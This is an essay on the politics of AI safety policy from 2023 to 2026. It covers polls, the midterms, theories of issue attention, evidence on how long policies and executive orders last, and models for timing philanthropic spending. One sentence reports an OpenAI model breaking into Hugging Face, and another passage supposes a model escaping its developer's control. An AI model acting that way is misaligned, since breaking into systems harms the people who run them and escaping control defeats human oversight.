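Americans were already worried about AI before 2026. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and in 2025 it found that 50% were. By 2025 Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned. A 2025 Gallup poll cited by NOTUS found that 80% wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

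Such questions measure the preferences people state to an interviewer, and the polls on SB 1047 showed how much the wording can change the answers. Gallup's question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, slower development. But few respondents would feel that drawback themselves, and accepting it in a poll does not mean they would base their vote on the issue. The election suggests that most did not. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). In July, after most of the money had gone into the primaries, Axios had also found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

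Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, Stan reported. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People can see a data centre, and they connect it with their electricity bills and water supply. But this opposition did not decide every race. In Utah's Republican primary, Representative Blake Moore declined to oppose a huge proposed data centre and beat a challenger who had made it a central issue.

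A different site, cleaner power or a guarantee about bills could satisfy voters who reject a data centre, but none of these makes an AI model safer. A broad moratorium like the one Lasher supports might slow frontier AI by limiting computing power, but that would be a side effect. Workers who fear for their jobs may want retraining, income support or limits on automation. Parents may want age checks and liability for chatbots that harm children. A company could meet all these demands and still train a model that helps someone make a pathogen or escapes its developer's control.

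The campaigners focused on concerns they knew were popular. When advocacy groups urged Democrats in April to refuse Leading the Future's support, they cited rising costs, harm to children, lost jobs, deepfakes and the power of a few companies. Stewart of Public First spoke of protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China. Neither list mentioned catastrophe. This was sensible campaigning, but it makes a vote for one of their candidates weak evidence of public concern about extinction or loss of control. Safety advocates gained allies who distrust AI companies, but those allies may be satisfied with a law on chatbots and electricity prices.

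### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Democrats will chair the committees, so they can call AI executives and administration officials to testify, demand documents such as the unpublished testing framework, and decide which bills get a hearing. Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, from which he pushed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans will also lack the majority they need to put another moratorium in a budget bill.

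The change will help block preemption more than it will help pass new safety rules. Democrats disagree about AI. Eight of their California members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, and some Democrats won with industry support. Because of the Senate's sixty-vote threshold and Trump's veto, any AI safety law before 2029 will almost certainly need Republican votes.

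## Why attention fell and returned, and how to value influence that may not last

Governments gave severe AI risk much less attention in 2025, then somewhat more in 2026. But Pew's surveys found that Americans' concern hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. An explanation of the retreat therefore has to be mainly about politicians, and a good one should also explain why attention returned.

### Five explanations of the retreat

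Jess Whittlestone, an adviser to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* after the Paris summit. She suggested that attention may have fallen because of changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. Others blame organised industry, or a backlash that safety advocates brought on themselves. These explanations lead to different expectations.

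| Explanation | When attention should fall | Where it should fall most | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Soon after a hostile government takes office | Countries where power changed hands | Another change of government |
| Organised industry | As proposals become binding and costly | Wherever companies have most to lose | Weaker lobbying, or rules that companies can live with |
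| Competition with China | After a Chinese advance | The United States, for measures that slow developers | A threat that testing helps to meet |
| Natural decline in attention | Gradually, once people see the costs | Everywhere | A new alarm |
| Provoked backlash | After safety advocates overreach | Wherever they were most visible | More modest demands, or different advocates |

The change of government best explains the timing in Washington, where President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day. It may also explain some of what happened at the Paris summit three weeks later. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the Americans insisted the summit statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations. If the report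 is right, American pressure kept existential risk out of the statement, which the United States then refused to sign.

But Governor Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed SB 1047 almost four months before Trump took office, and France had already chosen a wider agenda for its summit. In Britain, Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the Paris summit. Trump's return to office is also a poor explanation for 2026, when he himself signed an order on testing frontier models.

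Industry pressure is better at explaining which provisions disappeared. California and New York dropped the bans on dangerous releases, which companies had fought, but kept disclosure duties that the largest developers could accept. Voluntary testing, which companies mostly liked, survived in both Washington and London. But the amount of lobbying is a poor guide to official attention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia greatly increased their lobbying in 2026, just as Washington became more interested in testing.

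In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also blames industry for the French position. He quotes a remark that Cédric O, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, used to work with President Macron. This shows that Mistral had access to the government, but Macron had many reasons of his own to want investment in French data centres.

Mowshowitz also blames the panic over DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out on the day of Trump's inauguration. In his view, governments concluded that restraint was pointless because a competitor had already abandoned it, although DeepSeek had not fully caught up with the American laboratories. The panic came too late to explain Newsom's veto or the Republican platform of July 2024. Competition with China better explains what survived, such as chip controls and tests for cyberattacks, which also help a country compete.

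*Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023) argues that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses or overreach. SB 1047 would have imposed losses on some companies. Overreach is harder to judge, because opponents use the word for almost any rule they dislike. One test is whether opposition eased when safety advocates asked for less, and mostly it did not. Opposition to SB 1047 grew as its text became milder, and opponents still fought the voluntary testing order of 2026. The founders of effective accelerationism were already mocking effective altruists in 2022, before the altruists had won anything from governments.

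More modest demands would therefore have avoided only part of the backlash. A broader group of advocates might have helped more. In 2023 opponents could describe AI safety as the project of one movement with one main funder. That description was unfair to many of the people involved, but it was accurate enough to be damaging.

The change of government was probably the main reason the American retreat came when it did and was so abrupt, while industry had the most influence over which binding rules failed. Competition with China gave both the new administration and industry a respectable argument for their positions. The decline in attention, rather than any of these factors, best explains why the retreat did politicians so little harm.

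### Downs's cycle and Kingdon's windows

In a 1972 article about environmental concern, the American economist Anthony Downs described how attention to a problem rises and falls. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a realisation of what progress would cost, a gradual decline of interest, and a "post-problem" stage. By then the public has moved on, but the organisations it once demanded may still exist.

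AI fits the outline fairly well. Researchers worried about it for years before ChatGPT, politicians discovered it in 2023, the fight over SB 1047 made the costs clear in 2024, and interest fell in 2025. The third stage fits less well. Simonpoli (2023) explains that, in Downs's account, people lose enthusiasm when they see that a solution would require sacrifices from large groups of the population. SB 1047 would have required sacrifices from hardly any voters. The people who noticed the costs were executives, investors and the politicians who listened to them.

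Downs relied on impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. Activity did not fall back to its earlier level afterwards. In five areas that peaked mid-period, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before.

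That figure is less reliable than it looks. Education is one of the five, although the data put its peak in the 1970s, at the end of the period. The average leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s and was no more active afterwards than before. The researchers also counted closures as activity, so a high number does not necessarily mean a strong policy.

Their idea of "succession" is more useful for AI. They expected governments to replace an organisation with another working on a similar problem more often than to abolish it, because an established organisation has staff, clients and a recognised subject. The American institute has had three names in three years and still tests models. The idea does not predict whether the successor will do the same work, which was the main thing at stake in the American case.

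The political scientist John Kingdon described a more abrupt process in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarize it as having separate streams of problems, policies and politics. Occasionally a brief "policy window" opens in which someone can bring the three together. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves on before officials can design a solution from scratch, so advocates may need to have one ready. A window can close because a crisis passes, an important official leaves or no single proposal wins out, according to a summary of Kingdon on the Commons Library, a website for campaigners.

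Downs's theory suggests a slow decline in attention, while Kingdon's suggests a sudden one that follows events and changes of personnel. The American retreat of January 2025 was sudden, while the European one was slower and less complete. Kingdon's theory also fits the return of attention better. Anthropic's Mythos model supplied a problem, existing testing agreements supplied a policy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supplied political support inside an administration that had seemed uninterested.

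Congress also had a window after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but did not use it. Several bills competed and the Senate talks stalled before the election, which matches two of the usual reasons for failure. But Kingdon's framework can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because when nothing happens one can always say a stream was missing. The framework is more useful for advising people to have a proposal ready than for predicting which proposals will pass.

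### How long policies usually last

To study how long policies last, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all decided by 2.5 percentage points or less. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between winners and losers should mostly come from the result itself. A century later, just under 80% of the winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the losers. Passing a measure raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

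Altruists who estimate the value of a campaign often assume that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff concluded that this figure is more than ten times too low, although one reader replied that analysts may choose a short period to allow for benefits that fade. The explanation that best fits Freitas-Groff's data is that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote and then leave the policy alone, whether or not they would still choose it.

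His results apply best to statutory provisions that attract little interest, such as the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. They apply poorly to the gains of 2023, because none of those was a statute and AI still attracts interest. In his data, policies persisted less if they could be expected to attract more interest after the vote. A law can also remain in force after it has stopped mattering, which could happen to any rule with a fixed computing threshold if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

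Freitas-Groff also looked at a smaller set of proposals in Congress and found that the failed ones often passed later in a weaker form. That is roughly what happened to SB 1047, so the loss from the veto was the difference between that bill and SB 53, plus the delay of just over a year.

The main evidence on executive orders comes from survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied it to orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's survival depended on both its own features and the later political climate. A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that the signing president or a later one altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and revoked 31%.

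*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) extended the data to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. The average non-ceremonial order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. The risk was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party had controlled both the White House and Congress when the president signed the order. Presidents facing a divided government are thought to write more moderate orders.

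By these averages Biden's order had good prospects, because he signed it under a divided government and most orders survive even an opposing president. But the averages include many orders that no candidate ever mentioned, and Trump had promised at a rally to repeal this one. A safety advocate estimating the order's chances in 2023 should have started with the average, then raised the estimated risk of repeal a lot once the order appeared in the Republican platform.

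Lowande and Poznansky also asked whether revoking an order undoes what it achieved. In 2015 President Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military equipment from local police. The police gave them up within six months, and the Defense Department destroyed much of the equipment. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the police did not get the vehicles back. Orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff were also revoked less often, at 21% compared with 30% for other orders.

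Most of Biden's order was easy to reverse because it told officials to write guidance and companies to keep reporting. Its lasting effects came from finished work, such as published studies and test methods.

Patashnik has spent much of his career studying why some reforms last. In *Reforms at Risk* he examined cases including tax reform, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading, and found that lasting reforms break up the old arrangements and create new interests. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a policy is safer once companies or consumers have made investments that depend on it. He expects trouble for policies that spread benefits widely but impose heavy costs on a few groups, and AI safety rules fit that pattern under Wilson's theory. He also gives little weight to polls taken when a law passes, because organised groups matter more in the long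 run.

He cited research estimating that a new federal programme has about a 4 to 5% chance a year of being changed or ended during its first decade, and a 1% chance of being ended outright. Programmes that survive those years are much less likely to be changed or ended. Laws that only one party supported are more likely to be repealed.

This research is encouraging about the state laws and less so about everything else. Large developers have already hired staff to write the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and OpenAI and Anthropic both backed New York's version. Companies that comply have some reason to want their competitors to comply too. Independent auditors would have a stronger reason to defend the rules if California's new laws create enough work for them. But the companies that want weaker rules are also growing richer. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, warn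 that opponents often keep fighting after a law passes, and that even a reform's allies can undo it. George H. W. Bush was vice president when the 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, and as president he pushed for new ones.

Most of these studies cover periods when the parties were less hostile to each other. Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, which introduces an essay by Patashnik, notes that weaker polarization helped earlier programmes take root. The survival rates in these studies are therefore probably too optimistic for American AI policy in the 2020s.

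### A simple model of a fragile gain

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much durability is worth. Suppose a policy does 1 unit of good each year it is in force and has the same chance of ending permanently after each year. If that chance is 25%, the expected total is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 units. If it is 5%, the total is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 units. At the higher rate, the policy lasts four years on average, the length of a presidential term. The lower rate is close to the one Patashnik cited for new federal programmes.

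| Policy | Value over 5 years | Value over 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% yearly chance of permanent loss | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5% yearly chance of permanent loss | 4.5 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 25% yearly chance of loss, 50% yearly chance of return | 3.8 | 13.8 | In force two-thirds of the time |

The durable policy is worth five times as much as the fragile one over the long run, but only about one and a half times as much over five years. An altruist who expects the decisive period for AI to end by 2031 should therefore care much more about what a policy does than about how long it will last, while one who expects the danger to continue for decades should be willing to give up a lot to get a statute.

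The last row assumes a lost policy can return, as government testing partly did in 2026. In the long run, losses and recoveries must balance. If the policy is in force for a share *s* of the time, then 0.25 × *s* = 0.5 × (1 − *s*), so *s* is two-thirds. Over twenty years, this policy does slightly more good than one that has only a 5% yearly chance of loss but never returns once lost.

But altruists should count only the difference that their own work makes. Suppose officials would adopt the policy at the same 50% yearly rate even if nobody had won it the first time. The gap between the worlds with and without the early win would then shrink quickly, from 1 in the first year to 0.25 in the second and 0.0625 in the third, and would total only 1.33 years of the policy over time. If security officials would have built the same testing system after Mythos anyway, the early win was worth little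 more than a year of the policy.

Early work is worth more if it makes a lost policy more likely to return. Without trained staff, working tests and earlier agreements, the yearly chance of return might be 20% instead of 50%. The policy would then be in force 44% of the time rather than 67%, and its value over twenty years would fall from 13.8 to 10.1. Over five years, its value would fall only from 3.8 to 3.4, because a lost policy has less time to return.

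The model weights every year equally and counts a recovered policy as being as good as the original, but neither assumption holds for AI. The testing that returned in 2026 was mostly about cyberattacks, so someone who cares mainly about loss of control should count it as a partial recovery. A policy that returns only after an alarm may come too late if the first serious failure is the one that matters most.

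### Acting now, saving or building capacity

If the value of political work varies so much from year to year, altruists have to decide when to spend. The philosopher William MacAskill considered a broad version of this problem in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He argued that if humanity lasts for a very long time, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore think it very unlikely that people alive today are the most influential of all. He did not think the evidence was strong enough to overcome this. That favours saving, as does his point that later altruists will know more about how to improve the future.

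Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected that early generations have a special advantage, since they can prevent an extinction that would leave no later generations to have influence. A more practical reply is that a donor can justify spending now if this year offers better opportunities than the years in which the money could otherwise be used, even if this is not the most influential time in history. MacAskill later stressed how soon such opportunities might pass. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force decisions that would be hard to reverse.

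The economist Philip Trammell has made the main case for patient philanthropy. Most people and governments prefer benefits now to equal benefits later out of impatience. A donor who cares equally about all generations can invest while others spend, and so control a growing share of the money available for good causes. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a fund doubles in about 14 years and grows more than elevenfold in 50. The argument weakens if the fund might be seized, if its managers might abandon its purpose, or if the best opportunities are about to disappear.

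Volatility adds a reason to save, but only between political openings. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of bringing an opening, and money spent during one does five times as much good as in a quiet year. Savings earn 5% a year, but each year there is a 10% chance that they become useless, perhaps because AI's course has been settled. Money saved in a quiet year for the next opening would then do about 3.9 times as much good, on average, as money spent at once. During an opening it is better to spend, since five times as much good is more than the 3.9 times expected from waiting for the next one. If the yearly risk of savings becoming useless is 50%, saving does only 0.9 times as much good as spending at once, and the donor should spend even in a quiet year.

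The assumption that money does five times as much good during an opening is doubtful for AI policy. Openings attract other donors, as Public First's fundraising in 2026 showed, so an altruist who had saved for that moment would have joined many others. Some things also can't be bought quickly, such as the government's testing agreements and the British cyber tests, which no donor could have produced in the few weeks after Mythos appeared.

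This makes building capacity between openings more attractive than holding cash, at least for part of the money. Trained people and draft laws are ready to use when an opening comes, and testers do useful work in the meantime. But capacity also decays, as the American centre's rapid loss of directors shows, and a government can redirect it to other purposes. A sensible altruist would probably put most money into capacity in quiet years, keep a modest reserve and spend quickly during an opening. The closer the decisive period is, the smaller the reserve should be.

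### Altruists' reassessments

Whittlestone recommended much the same mixture after Paris. She wanted safety advocates to make better arguments, prepare regulation that was not yet politically possible, and meanwhile promote policies that reduced AI risk while serving other goals. Her examples included faster vaccine development, better government monitoring of AI and plans for a crisis. She insisted that the other goals be genuine, because advisers who disguise the purpose of a safety measure will lose politicians' trust. She also said that a "stunning new capability" or a prominent failure might revive concern, and both happened within about three months in 2026.

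Ó hÉigeartaigh was more openly self-critical, writing in the RUSI article that many in the field, "myself included", had underestimated how fast and how far political priorities were shifting. He advised against trying to bring safety back into the next summit alongside inclusion, economic growth and social harms, because the result would be vague on all of them. He preferred separate talks on security and the most advanced models, which he thought the United States might accept.

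He was largely right about what Washington would accept, as the June 2026 order showed. But the narrow focus meant that the order left out loss of control, one of his main worries. He had also hoped that the British and American institutes would test models together before release, but in September 2026 the White House asked companies to keep new models from the British.

In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier risks and one for public benefits, or creating a new forum if that failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear energy, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed civilian uses, which made it easier to discuss dangers. They also hoped Britain and the European Union would form a bloc to manage AI risk. The New Delhi summit made safety one theme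 among seven, and Britain took its later proposals to the G20.

Mowshowitz drew the gloomiest conclusion. He wrote that he no longer believed the summits would recover, and that their concrete legacy would probably be the companies' safety frameworks. In his view, such voluntary commitments work only if there are few companies, they are willing to cooperate, outsiders can see what they do, and a government would step in if they broke their word. He thought only the first condition was more or less met. He was right about the summits, which have produced no firmer limits since, but too pessimistic about the Trump administration, which intervened against a developer sixteen months later, though not over a broken commitment.

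By 2026 safety advocates had changed their methods in ways that addressed these criticisms. They campaigned with groups that care about children, consumers and families, and raised money for candidates from both parties, which made it harder to describe AI safety as one movement's cause.

### Who deserves credit for 2023

Reassessing the strategy also depends on how much the altruists achieved. Critics who accused a donor's network of taking over Washington credited the altruists with a great deal of influence. Altruists who raise money for policy work have a reason to agree that their influence was large. Others give most of the credit to ChatGPT.

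Freitas-Groff's comparison of narrow winners and losers suggests that a win is better judged by what would have been in place later without it. Britain would probably have held some kind of AI summit and set up some kind of testing body within a few years anyway. If so, the altruists' contribution was to bring the institute forward and put loss of control among its early priorities. Two or three years can matter a lot if the institute spends them developing tests that nobody else has. The case that the win mattered is weaker for Biden's reporting duty, which produced one survey before Trump ended it.

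A fair account of the altruists' influence must also subtract the harm it did. If they helped cause the policies of 2023, they also helped cause some of the opposition, including the industry's super PACs. Someone who thinks ChatGPT made both regulation and lobbying inevitable should give the altruists little credit or blame. It is inconsistent to credit them with most of the policies but treat the backlash as bad luck.
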